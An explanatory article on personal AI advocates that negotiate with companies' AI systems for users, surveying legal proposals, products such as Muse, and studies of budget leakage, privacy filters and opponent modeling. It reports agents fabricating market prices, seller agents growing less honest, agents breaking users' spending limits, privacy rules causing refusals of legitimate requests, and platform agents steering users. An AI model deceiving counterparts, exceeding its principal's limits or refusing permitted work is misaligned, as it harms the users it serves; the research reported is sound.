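# Personal AI advocates: agents that deal with companies' AI systems on a user's behalf

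## What a personal AI advocate is and who proposes one

A personal AI advocate is an AI agent that acts for one user in dealings with companies and their AI systems. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out tasks, such as filling in a form or placing a phone call, with little supervision. Current agents run on language models. Unlike an ordinary shopping assistant, an advocate is meant to take the customer's side wherever the interests of customer and company diverge. Legal scholars described the idea before the technology could support it. Computer scientists and a consumer organization have since drawn up their own proposals, and technology companies have begun to sell agents that do part of an advocate's job.

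*When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a column in The Business Times, describes the columnist's trial of Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse found a similar, cheaper plan from the columnist's internet provider. It then offered to phone the provider's hotline and ask for the retention team, the staff who try to keep customers from leaving, to seek a lower bill.

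The columnist here is the principal, the person an agent acts for. The company may answer the call with a person, software or both. A seller's AI is any AI system that a business uses to sell to customers, bargain with them, set prices for them or answer them. The term covers both a voice bot on the hotline and a program that shows a human clerk which discount to offer.

Two prices matter in such a call: willingness to pay, which is the most a buyer would pay rather than go without, and the reservation price, which is the limit beyond which a party to a negotiation would walk away. Suppose a customer pays $80 a month for home internet and would pay up to $100 rather than go without it. A rival offers a comparable line for $65, and the customer counts the bother of switching as $5 a month. The customer's reservation price with the present provider is then $70, because above that the rival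 is the better deal. The provider's is $50, because it would rather lose the customer than charge less. Any price between $50 and $70 is better for both sides than the customer leaving. Consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price paid, is $20 at the present price, $30 at $70 and $50 at $50. The final price depends largely on what each side knows about the other. A provider that can tell that this customer never compares offers has little reason to go below $80.

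The provider usually knows more than the customer. Its system can draw on the customer's own record and on data from many earlier calls, including which customers left at which price. The customer calls rarely and cannot inspect the provider's system. The Business Times notes that retailers in the United States already use AI to find out which shoppers will stay and which will leave at a given price.

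The remedy that advocates of the idea propose is to give the customer an AI as well. It would have several jobs:

- It learns what its principal wants and decides how much of that to reveal.
- It engages in counter-modeling, which means forming and using a picture of what the seller's AI wants, knows and will do next.
- It negotiates prices and terms.
- It warns its principal when another AI is trying to persuade them.
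- It looks for hidden fees, for dark patterns (interface or conversational designs that steer people into choices against their interests) and for personalized pricing, the practice of setting a price for a particular person from data about that person.
- It orders, pays, cancels and returns goods within the limits its principal sets.

### The idea before language models

Software that bargains for shoppers is older than chatbots. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) cite Impulse and MARI, two MIT Media Lab projects from 2000 to 2002. A shopper entered preferences about price, warranty or the seller's reputation. The system then negotiated with sellers, and the shopper confirmed or declined any deal it reached.

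Gal and Elkin-Koren, two law professors at the University of Haifa, asked what would happen to markets if people routinely bought this way. Their "algorithmic consumer" collects data about the user and the available offers, works out what the user needs, and compares the options. It then chooses one and completes the purchase, including negotiation, contract and payment, rather than only recommending a product. In their running example, sensors on a pet and in its food bag show when supplies run low. The software infers from the adoption of a second pet that demand will double, and it orders the best deal without consulting the owner.

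Gal and Elkin-Koren expected real gains for buyers. Software can compare far more offers than a person with two hours to spare, and it can check contract terms that almost nobody reads. Packaging and the chocolate next to the till don't influence its choices. Algorithms could also pool many customers into one virtual buyer, so that sellers could no longer observe what any single customer wanted or would pay. Gal and Elkin-Koren expected sellers to respond, leading to an "algorithm war" in which each side looks for the other's weaknesses and the winner takes the larger share of the gains from trade.

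In Gal and Elkin-Koren's analysis, the user's gain depends on how much better the algorithm buys than a person would, how strong its position is against suppliers, and what share of the benefit its provider passes on. Providers with market power over their own users can keep more of the benefit. Personal data is one source of that power, since a user who cannot take years of purchase history to a competing service will find it hard to leave. Gal and Elkin-Koren also compare the algorithm to a credence good, such as a car repair, whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after paying for it. They expect most people to accept its choices the way they accept online contracts.

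Ben-Shahar (2025) described a more hopeful future in *Can Consumers Roar Back?*, a review of later scholarship on the subject. Once algorithmic consumers spread, mandatory disclosures would be redundant and dark patterns harmless. Privacy rules might even backfire, because agents perform best when they know a lot about the people they serve. This future depends on agents that sellers cannot easily fool and that providers do not steer, and Gal and Elkin-Koren had doubted that either condition would hold.

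### Agent advocates and platform agents

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) treat who controls the agent as a central question. They start with intermediaries in general and ask whether an intermediary represents one party or acts as a go-between for several, whose interests it advances, and how far it determines what the parties can do with each other. A lawyer, for example, should represent one client, while a matchmaker is a go-between. They describe large digital platforms as go-betweens that serve their own interests and set the terms on which everyone else interacts.

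A platform agent is an AI agent that a platform company controls and designs to act in the company's interest. For practical purposes, this includes any AI agent from a company that also sells to the user or earns money from others who do. An agent advocate represents only its user. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what it does. Kapoor and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum and want agents to be as close to the advocate end as safety allows.

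They expect platform agents to prevail unless somebody intervenes. Platform companies already have users, and can train agents on the records of those users' everyday tasks. These companies have also invested billions in AI models and will want a return. Their challengers OpenAI and xAI are unlikely to change this, since they want to become platforms themselves.

The harm they fear comes from what the agent learns about its user. Current recommendation systems predict behaviour from statistics on billions of people, which has a marginal effect across a population and usually little effect on any one person. An agent that knew its user as well as a close friend does could influence that user individually. It could favour products from the company that owns it or from advertisers, and a user who had stopped comparing offers would be unlikely to notice. Leaving would also become harder each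 year as the agent learned more. These predictions come from a position paper that reasons from incentives, and its evidence is about today's platforms, including research on how Amazon ranks its own products in search results.

Kapoor and colleagues call for capable AI models that no platform owns and for affordable public computing power to run them, because they expect Meta or Google to license their open models on terms that forbid agents that draw revenue away from them. They want competition authorities to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Gal, Elkin-Koren and the legal scholar Rory Van Loo had foreseen a related danger, that systems would work best with the platform's own agent. Kapoor and colleagues also propose that users be able to take their data to another provider and that agents carry credentials stating what they are and who is responsible for them. Independent clearinghouses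 would watch transactions for fraud, collusion and manipulation, and offer recourse when something goes wrong. Users could also instruct their agents to deal only with equally capable agents, which would guard against a capability gap, a difference in strength between the AI models acting for the two sides.

The paper treats several objections as serious. People may prefer platform agents because they are convenient, and hundreds of millions already use chatbots from platform companies. Nobody has found a way to guarantee that an agent is loyal to the user it represents. Companies that build advocates have the same profit motive as other companies and may later turn their products into platform agents. Earlier attempts to decentralize digital services often failed.

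Kapoor and colleagues answer the last point by arguing that agents have an advantage over earlier tools because they can work around network effects, for instance by combining feeds from several social networks in one place. This is a fair reply to the history of failure, but it does less to address the profit motive. Open models let a new firm replace one that has stopped acting in users' interests, but a user whose data and habits are tied to the old firm gains little unless the data can move too. The paper also calls agent advocates a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off, but this cannot be literally true if the platforms stand to lose their dominance.

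### The Loyal Agents initiative

Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit that tests products, and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab take a more cooperative approach, which allows agents to come from the large companies. Their joint project examines what any agent should owe its user and how to check that the agent delivers it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* sets out the aim of agents that are "loyal by design" and describes plans for a neutral service to rate them. Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* lists the project's three main questions: how agents can transact securely, what legal duties they should owe, and how to keep them in line with consumers' preferences. These duties include the duty of loyalty, which legally requires acting in the principal's interest and free of undisclosed conflicts.

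The first workshop covered basic questions such as how consumers authorize an agent and who is responsible for its mistakes. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* says the second brought together researchers, policy specialists and people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SAP and Visa. One group worked on authorization, because existing standards assume predictable software and language models can respond differently to the same instruction. Another discussed how to test trustworthiness, including by having one language model judge another. A third considered an open format for personal preferences, possibly based on the Human Context Protocol, a proposed link between AI applications and separate stores of a user's data. The workshop's inclusion of OpenAI differs from the approach of Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, who count the company among the aspiring platforms.

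The project chose an ordinary purchase for its prototypes. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes a customer whose dishwasher fails. The agent shortlists well-rated models that fit the kitchen, orders one, reports a musty smell to the manufacturer, checks the return policy, and arranges a return and refund. The developers planned to build these steps in order of difficulty. Research comes first because the agent does not have to log in or deal with another party. Returns come last because the agent must work out eligibility and coordinate between a retailer and a delivery firm.

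These first use cases assumed a single agent that did not negotiate or deal with other agents. Consumer Reports left both for later exploration. That order is reasonable for engineers, but the initiative's first designs therefore did not cover the call that Muse offered to make for the columnist.

### What is on offer in late 2026

Companies have moved faster. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) described Muse as an agent that can negotiate, fill in forms, buy things and lower bills, and that asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. The basic version is free in the United States. Meta says more than 10 million people have used it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026).

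Meta's Muse makes phone calls only for subscribers, who pay $20 or $100 a month, and only to businesses in the United States. Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you* describes how Muse finds the number, selects the details to pass on, works through the menus and waits on hold. Many businesses hang up on it. Engadget describes a call in which Muse waited on the line to ask a Volvo dealership about its next free appointment. The call involved no haggling, and the man who published a recreation of it works for Meta. Meta's statement gives no figures for savings, so it is hard to judge from it how well Muse bargains.

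Amazon has blocked Muse, while PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster give it access, according to PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026). OpenAI has closed Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT. PYMNTS takes this as a sign that signing up merchants does not make shoppers buy through an agent.

Other agents that make calls include Google, Genspark, Instinct's Concierge and CALL-E, according to Tom's Guide. An earlier example came from DoNotPay, a company that sells consumer services such as subscription tracking. According to Fast Company's *DoNotPay will now call customer service hotlines for you*, its bot phoned customer service lines and argued the user's case. DoNotPay's founder said that OpenAI's GPT-4o model, released in 2024, had cut the delay before each reply from three seconds to under one, fast enough for a live conversation.

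Muse does much of what an advocate does, but it is a platform agent because Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* calls this a policy that Meta could revoke, at least until the company releases a promised version whose contents Meta cannot read. Sellers may also come to pay for the buyer's agent more directly. Meta expects most users to stay on the free tier, and PYMNTS names merchant commissions as one way to cover the cost of running Muse.

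To bargain well over an internet bill, an agent should know the highest price the customer would accept and whether their threat to leave is serious, which are the facts the provider would most like to have. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reports that people who want the most from agents must give up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data. Delegation might remove the imbalance between customer and provider, or it might replace it with one between the customer and an agent that knows their highest price, belongs to someone else and is hard to inspect.

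## How the advocate learns what its user wants, and what it gives away

An advocate can learn what its user wants by interviewing them, studying their past purchases, or reading preferences and spending limits they have written down. Researchers call this preference elicitation. Any of these methods can leave the advocate with a wrong idea of what the user wants, and the seller may be able to find out what the advocate has learned.

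### Interviews, past purchases and written limits

The AI financial adviser in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) interviews the user until it judges that the answers cover a fixed list of topics, such as acceptable risk. A fixed list misses whatever its author left out. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), the model picks each question, decides when it has enough information, and writes the answers up as numbered rules. A model that makes this decision itself may stop too early. Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in which agents traded for the company's employees, also began with interviews.

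Users also limit what an agent can learn by interviewing them. The simulated users in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) include some who dislike all questions and some who answer only at the beginning. An agent cannot ask them about a trade-off that comes up halfway through a negotiation. *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes that people's judgments also vary with context and framing, so it records how often someone chooses one option over another instead of a single fixed ranking.

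An advocate could fill gaps in what it knows about its user by guessing. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimated people's trade-offs, such as their willingness to pay, before it had any data on their choices. The estimates were about as useful as data from 6 to 40 surveyed users, depending on the dataset. Most of their value came from the model's knowledge of the task, and little from information about the individual. The model also assigned them far too much certainty. An advocate that relies on such guesses will treat its user largely as a typical customer.

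Past purchases are evidence about the actual person, but they also reflect prices and the person's income at the time. Someone who bought the cheapest headphones throughout university may have wanted better ones, and may now have a salary. If the advocate shortlists only products like the old ones, each new purchase will seem to confirm the profile, and the user will stay stuck with old tastes. Writing about privacy in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) similarly note that records show what users did, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. *Agentic-Priors* proposes that future systems revise their first estimate when a user's choices contradict it, which helps only if the advocate sometimes offers something unfamiliar.

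Written preferences give the user more control, but they are easy to misread. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) argues that an agent must capture indifference as well as rankings. A user who lists two brands may not care which one they get, and an agent that treats the order as a ranking could needlessly pay $40 more for the first. An agent can also apply a rule too broadly. One user in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences*, when asked about drinks with a meal, answered "Cold, always," which an agent could wrongly apply to morning coffee.

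A spending limit is an imprecise guide to what a user will pay for a particular product. A user with a $200 budget for headphones may think a basic pair is worth only $80. Limits can also change during a negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as negotiators for simulated users. In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements the models reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

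### What the conversation reveals

The facts an advocate needs about its user also shape what it tells the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car under orders to hide the owner's $12,000 minimum. The agent can fail by naming the figure or by remarking that the owner seems "pretty motivated."

In Liu's tests, models revealed their user's limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. One model, negotiating a credit from an internet provider, wrote that its client would file a complaint unless the provider offered at least $145, and the deal closed at exactly that amount.

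Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a seller could work out a user's spending limit even if the advocate never mentioned one. In their experiment, an AI buyer discussed wireless headphones with an AI seller for up to four turns. The shop stocked five models priced from $49.99 to $399.99, and the seller could offer discounts of up to 10%. A third AI, which couldn't see the catalogue, then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

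The researchers gave half of the buyer agents a maximum budget in dollars, with strict orders to keep it confidential. They gave the other half a description of the customer and no budget. At the $200 level, the description was of a mid-career consultant who flies often and wants strong noise cancellation and a reliable premium product. The researchers ran 60 conversations for each type of instruction at each of six levels, 720 in all.

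| Customer's limit | Mean estimate when the buyer had a description | Mean estimate when the buyer had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The main measure is the slope, the average rise in the estimate for each extra dollar in the customer's limit. A slope of 0 means that the estimates do not respond to the limit. The slope was 1.00 for agents with a description and 0.21 for agents with a secret budget. At the $200 level, the estimate was closer to the limit for agents with a secret budget, but only by coincidence, since a $150 budget led to the same estimate of $185.

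Alavi and Nozari call the cause role coherence, meaning that the agent shops as the customer it represents would. The agent for a graduate student on a tight budget debated whether a better pair was worth another $40. The agent for an audiophile asked about technical details and did not object to a price of $399.99. The slope was still 0.93 when the researchers removed jobs, hobbies and other personal details from the transcripts, and 0.85 when they instead rewrote the descriptions without any words about money.

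The same model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator, so the experiment doesn't compare models. Using one model may also make the leak look larger than it would be elsewhere, because a model's association between audiophiles and expensive headphones can affect both how the buyer talks and how the estimator reads the conversation. Alavi and Nozari also invented the customers and assigned each description a limit, and a real consultant might pay more or less than $200. The estimates also varied with the wording of the description, with means of $290, $386 and $480 for three descriptions of a customer with a $300 limit.

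The two instructions also differ in two ways. Agents given a dollar budget were told to keep it secret, while those given a description were not told to hide anything. Alavi and Nozari conclude that privacy instructions cannot stop this kind of leak, but they did not test an agent with both a description and an instruction to shop discreetly. They edited the transcripts afterwards, and some still contained requests for something "reasonably priced."

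### What a leaked limit costs

The experiment did not measure any loss of money, since the shop had list prices and the seller never saw the estimates. Suppose instead that the seller could see them, and that a user would pay up to $200 for headphones the shop would sell for as little as $80. The seller's AI opens with its estimate of the user's limit, the advocate replies with $80, and the two settle on the midpoint.

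The headphones sell for $100 if the seller's AI estimates the user's limit at $120, and for $140 if it correctly infers that the limit is $200. That $40 increase cuts consumer surplus from $100 to $60. A seller that refuses to move from its opening offer would gain even more from the better estimate, because the price would rise from $120 to $200 and leave the user with no surplus.

Errors can also do harm. The estimator in Alavi and Nozari's experiment put the limit of customers with a $200 limit at $260 on average, and a seller that insisted on $260 would lose the sale. Customers with low limits may even benefit when the seller can infer those limits. After the researchers rewrote the student's description without mentioning money, the mean estimate of the student's limit rose from $88 to $142.

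Liu used a scripted opponent to measure how much an agent loses by stating its user's limit outright. On Liu's scale, 0 is a deal at the user's limit and 1 is the best deal that a faithful agent could reach. A simple rule-based agent scored 0.70 on average, but 0.00 when Liu added one sentence stating the limit, because the opponent then offered exactly that amount and would not improve on it. The same sentence lowered the scores of two language models by about 0.3, counting only cases where they reached a deal with or without the sentence and kept the limit private when it was not added. Liu describes this opponent as harsher than current AI sellers, which often fail to exploit a limit they know.

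### Instructions and disclosure rules

The easiest defense is to instruct the agent not to reveal the user's private information. Li and Shi (one of whom works for Pine AI, whose agent negotiates bills) wrote seven rules for an agent's instructions and tested them on 13 models. They found that measures that reduced leaks also made agents refuse more of the user's legitimate requests, such as summarizing the user's notes. Liu tried these rules on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. A checklist of the agent's duties made no clear difference. A program designed to block unauthorized deals stopped nearly all of them but did not prevent leaks, because it did not inspect messages.

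Better rules would specify what the agent may disclose and to whom. The usual starting point is data minimization, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes as collecting, keeping and disclosing no more than a stated purpose requires. The information required depends on the task. In an example from *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an agent may need to share a postal address to arrange a delivery but not to get product support. The rules should also cover tool calls, the structured requests that an agent sends to other software, because the agent can disclose private facts in them without mentioning those facts in the conversation.

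*Say Something Else* (2026) frames the task as telling the other side just enough to satisfy it. In a call about an internet bill, the provider needs the account number and perhaps a rival's offer, but not the customer's salary or the most they would pay. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to work out whether the other side needs each fact before sharing anything.

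### Separating private facts from the part that talks

The model that talks to outsiders cannot reveal a fact it never receives. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a system in which one model filters the user's data before a second model talks to outsiders. Abdelnabi and colleagues extended this idea with a filter that can make facts less precise as well as share or block them. In their travel example, a home address becomes the Paris area and a budget becomes a range, while spending history stays private. The filter never sees the seller's messages, so the seller cannot persuade it to release more. A second filter converts those messages into fixed fields, such as price and star rating, and discards everything else.

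Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters in simulated travel bookings, where the other side tried to extract private facts. With GPT-5 as the assistant, 88.5% of these attempts succeeded without protection, 29.3% with the data filter alone and 7.8% with both filters. The quality of the travel plans held steady or improved for most models. A smaller comparison included a filter modelled on AirGapAgent that shares any relevant fact in full and blocks the rest. With that filter, 67.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.5% with the two new filters.

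These figures count particular facts an attacker obtained. They do not show whether a seller could still infer willingness to pay from the advocate's questions and reactions, as in the headphone experiment. An agent given only a budget range also can't determine exactly when to walk away, so something else has to check each offer against the user's real limit.

The user could check the agent's offers. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a set-up in which only the user sees the private value, and the agent must ask for guidance before it makes or accepts an offer. This makes delegation less convenient. Software on the user's own device could check the offers instead. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes keeping budgets off external servers and using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing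 the data behind it.

### Hiding the pattern

An agent's offers can reveal its user's budget even if the agent never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) describes a customer, Alice, with a budget of $3,000 for health insurance. Her agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the insurer assumes that each later increase will also be 40% of the one before, it can calculate that the offers will level off at about $3,017.

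Rani's remedy is to add random amounts to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, and to cap each offer at the budget. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, three prediction programs had estimated the budget correctly 82% to 83% of the time. An estimate counted as correct if it was off by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets. With the random amounts added, accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. The share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%, and deals took about 1.4 times as long to reach.

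Rani reports that deal quality rose slightly, from 0.890 to 0.908, but the measure is the final price divided by the agent's private limit. For a buyer like Alice, the increase means paying a little more. The simulated observer only watched, whereas a real seller could make offers designed to test the limit. Rani's formal privacy guarantee assumes that offers stop at a publicly known ceiling, but the tested agent stopped at its private budget, which a careful observer might notice.

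Other proposals restrict what the seller can keep or connect to a particular person. In the theoretical model in *NDAI Agreements* (2025), both sides' agents bargain inside a sealed computing environment that deletes the session if either side leaves without a deal. This would prevent a seller from saving what it learned in a failed negotiation, but its agent could still use the information during the talks.

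Alavi and Nozari suggest three further defenses, none of which they tested. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request, the advocate could present a different profile in each session, or a service could combine many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. The last idea resembles the pooled virtual buyer that Gal and Elkin-Koren proposed. All three make the advocate's service less personal. A generic request for headphones with noise cancellation reveals less about the consultant than an account of their flights and client calls, but makes the pair that suits them harder to find.

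## How the advocate models the seller's AI

A seller's AI can estimate a customer's limit from the way the customer's advocate talks, and the advocate can try to estimate the seller's limit in the same way. In a call about an internet bill, the advocate would want to know how low the provider will go and whether a refusal is final. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) lists what negotiation software usually estimates about the other side: how it makes offers, how much it values each term, which offers it accepts, its deadline and its reservation price. The rule for accepting offers is especially useful because, as *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) explains, an agent that knows the rule can choose whichever acceptable offer suits it best.

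### From a first guess to an offer

The advocate starts with a prior, its initial belief about the seller's goals and limits. It gathers evidence from the seller's offers and replies, updates the belief, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis about the seller, such as "its limit is $60," and e is evidence, such as an early price cut. P(h) is the prior. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is the probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses. P(h | e) is the updated belief.

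Suppose an item is worth $90 to the user. The lowest price the seller will accept is either $60 or $75, and the advocate considers these equally likely. A seller with a $60 limit makes an early concession with probability 0.8, and a seller with a $75 limit does so with probability 0.2. The advocate can then make one final offer.

| What the advocate has seen | Belief that the limit is $60 | Expected gain from offering $62 | Expected gain from offering $76 |
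|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| An early concession | 0.8 | $22.40 | $14.00 |
| No early concession | 0.2 | $5.60 | $14.00 |

An offer of $62 would leave the user $28 better off, but only a seller with the low limit would accept it, so the expected gain is initially 0.5 × $28 = $14. Either seller would accept $76, which also gains the user $14. After an early concession, the probability that the seller has the low limit is, by Bayes' rule, (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, which raises the expected gain from offering $62 to 0.8 × $28 = $22.40. Without a concession, the advocate should offer $76. Half of all negotiations include an early concession, so an advocate that takes concessions into account gains $18.20 on average, $4.20 more than one that ignores them.

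This works only while sellers with different limits behave differently. If a company programs its AI to concede early in every negotiation, the probability of a concession is 1 under both hypotheses, so the belief stays at 0.5 and the two offers are again worth $14 each. An advocate that still used the old probabilities would offer $62 and expect to gain $22.40, but it would average only $14 and lose half of the deals.

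A seller with the low limit can do even better by never conceding early. The advocate then offers $76, which is $16 above the seller's limit, instead of the $62 it would have offered after an early concession.

### How far to trust the evidence

Working systems depend on similar assumptions. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps a list of hypotheses about the opponent's preferences and updates them using the opponent's numerical offers and, with a language model's help, its messages. It assumes that the opponent gradually lowers its demands. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent (Extended Abstract)* (2019) describes a stricter version of this assumption, in which the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate. A company could make either assumption false by programming its AI to concede irregularly.

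Refusals are ambiguous too. The agents in *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) count terms from rejected offers as evidence of what the opponent will not accept, but a seller may reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 closed only about 7% of deals with a seller instructed to be stubborn. If a seller would refuse almost any price, an advocate learns little about its limit from its refusals.

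Statements from a seller's AI may be even weaker evidence. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), training buyer and seller agents together lowered a measure of the seller's honesty by 0.24 to 0.43, depending on the method, while buyers became more credulous. Training can also make buyers' agents less honest. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues trained a small model to bargain, and it began to cite market prices it had made up.

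Language models also make mistakes when they interpret honest evidence. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over five issues and asked a model to describe the other side from one negotiator's position. It identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its estimate of the other side's reservation value, the multi-issue equivalent of a reservation price, was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its stated confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

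The model also tended to attribute its own priorities to others. When Li and colleagues showed it the same transcript but changed its own stake, its accuracy was 66.6% if its priorities matched those of the person it was describing and 51.6% if they were reversed. An advocate for someone who cares most about price could too readily assume that the seller does too, and miss a concession on delivery or warranty that the seller would easily make. These results all come from one model, so others may make this mistake more or less often.

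### When the agent already knows what the other side wants

Better inference about the seller's AI helps an advocate only if it can use what it learns. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce gave agents the other side's priorities, which removed most of the guesswork. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated a car purchase with ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Both agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model.

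Each agent had a private utility function, a formula that scores any contract x:

U(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + … + θ₂₀φ₂₀(x)

Each φ describes one feature of the contract on a scale from 0 to 1, and each θ is the weight the agent gives that feature. The ten terms produce 20 features because every option, such as a colour, is a separate feature. The researchers drew the weights at random, but a buyer's weight on price was always negative. Suppose a buyer's weight is −0.3 on price and 0.1 on an extended warranty. On a price scale from $20,000 to $45,000, paying $5,000 more lowers the buyer's utility by 0.06, so the buyer should pay it for the warranty.

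The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, which differed in who received a ranked list of the other side's priorities: neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both. The list came with advice to trade on those priorities and never to concede anything without getting something in return. The results below are on a scale where 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

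| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Joint welfare | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Joint welfare, the sum of the two scores, rose from 1.096 to 1.148, but the gains often went to the side without the list. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The reported standard errors suggest that the buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. A buyer that knew the seller's priorities gained only 0.016, which could also be due to chance. This last result suggests that even a correct picture of the seller may not help an advocate's user much.

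The agents given the list had understood it. Another language model read the agents' reasoning and compared the priorities they attributed to the other side with that side's true top five. Agents with the list reached an accuracy of about 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, although sellers improved more slowly than buyers. Agents without it were less accurate but still did better than chance. The score for agents with the list is weak evidence of their ability to infer preferences, because their instructions contained the answers.

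To find out why this knowledge helped so little, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

Concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(θ) × Δ

Δ is the change in a feature since the agent's previous offer. In the first formula, d is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of that feature. The second formula averages over the K features that matter most to the agent itself. A strategic agent would concede and gain something in the same offer, but when these agents conceded, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. In the conditions where only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

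Sellers generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. The own-gain measure doesn't count any favour that the other side returns in its next offer, so it may understate how much the agents traded. The final scores do count these favours, and they also show little benefit from the list.

Across 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price closely followed the first price that either agent proposed and had little connection to how much weight either agent gave to price. This tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned is called anchoring.

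The researchers then required both agents to plan a trade before each offer, naming something to give up and something to demand in return. Among agents with the list, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% without making the deals more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable by itself, but the exchange brought the agents no closer to a deal.

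Some of the sellers' generosity may come from the instructions' emphasis on making a deal. The walk-away point was also very low because it was the worst contract within the agent's permitted range. A company could give its own AI a firm minimum margin and less encouragement to agree.

### Whether stronger models would change the result

Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. When only the buyer had it, the buyer lost 0.013 and the seller gained 0.037, though these differences were within the noise. The trade plan again brought no clear gain in efficiency. The main change was that DeepSeek's buyers also gave in to what they thought the other side wanted.

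*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found a similar gap in other games, testing three smaller open models on simple matrix games, a version of poker and a hidden-identity game. The study used statistical probes of the models' internal activity to read their estimates of hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. These internal estimates were usually more accurate than the models' stated beliefs, and acting optimally on the internal estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. The models also drifted away from Bayes' rule as the games went on, which is a problem for an advocate in a long negotiation.

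Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research offer a possible explanation. Their untrained model inferred the other side's preferences with 62% accuracy but predicted its next action with only about 54%. Across the versions they trained, negotiation results correlated with accuracy in predicting the next action, but hardly with accuracy in inferring preferences. An advocate that has inferred that a provider wants a two-year contract also has to predict what the provider will offer in return.

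Telling the small model to reason about the other side lowered its average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples of such reasoning raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on actions alone. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, also helped the model resist anchoring. In one negotiation over an item listed at $275, the untrained model opened at its private target of $209 and eventually accepted $275. The trained model opened at $150 and settled for $190.

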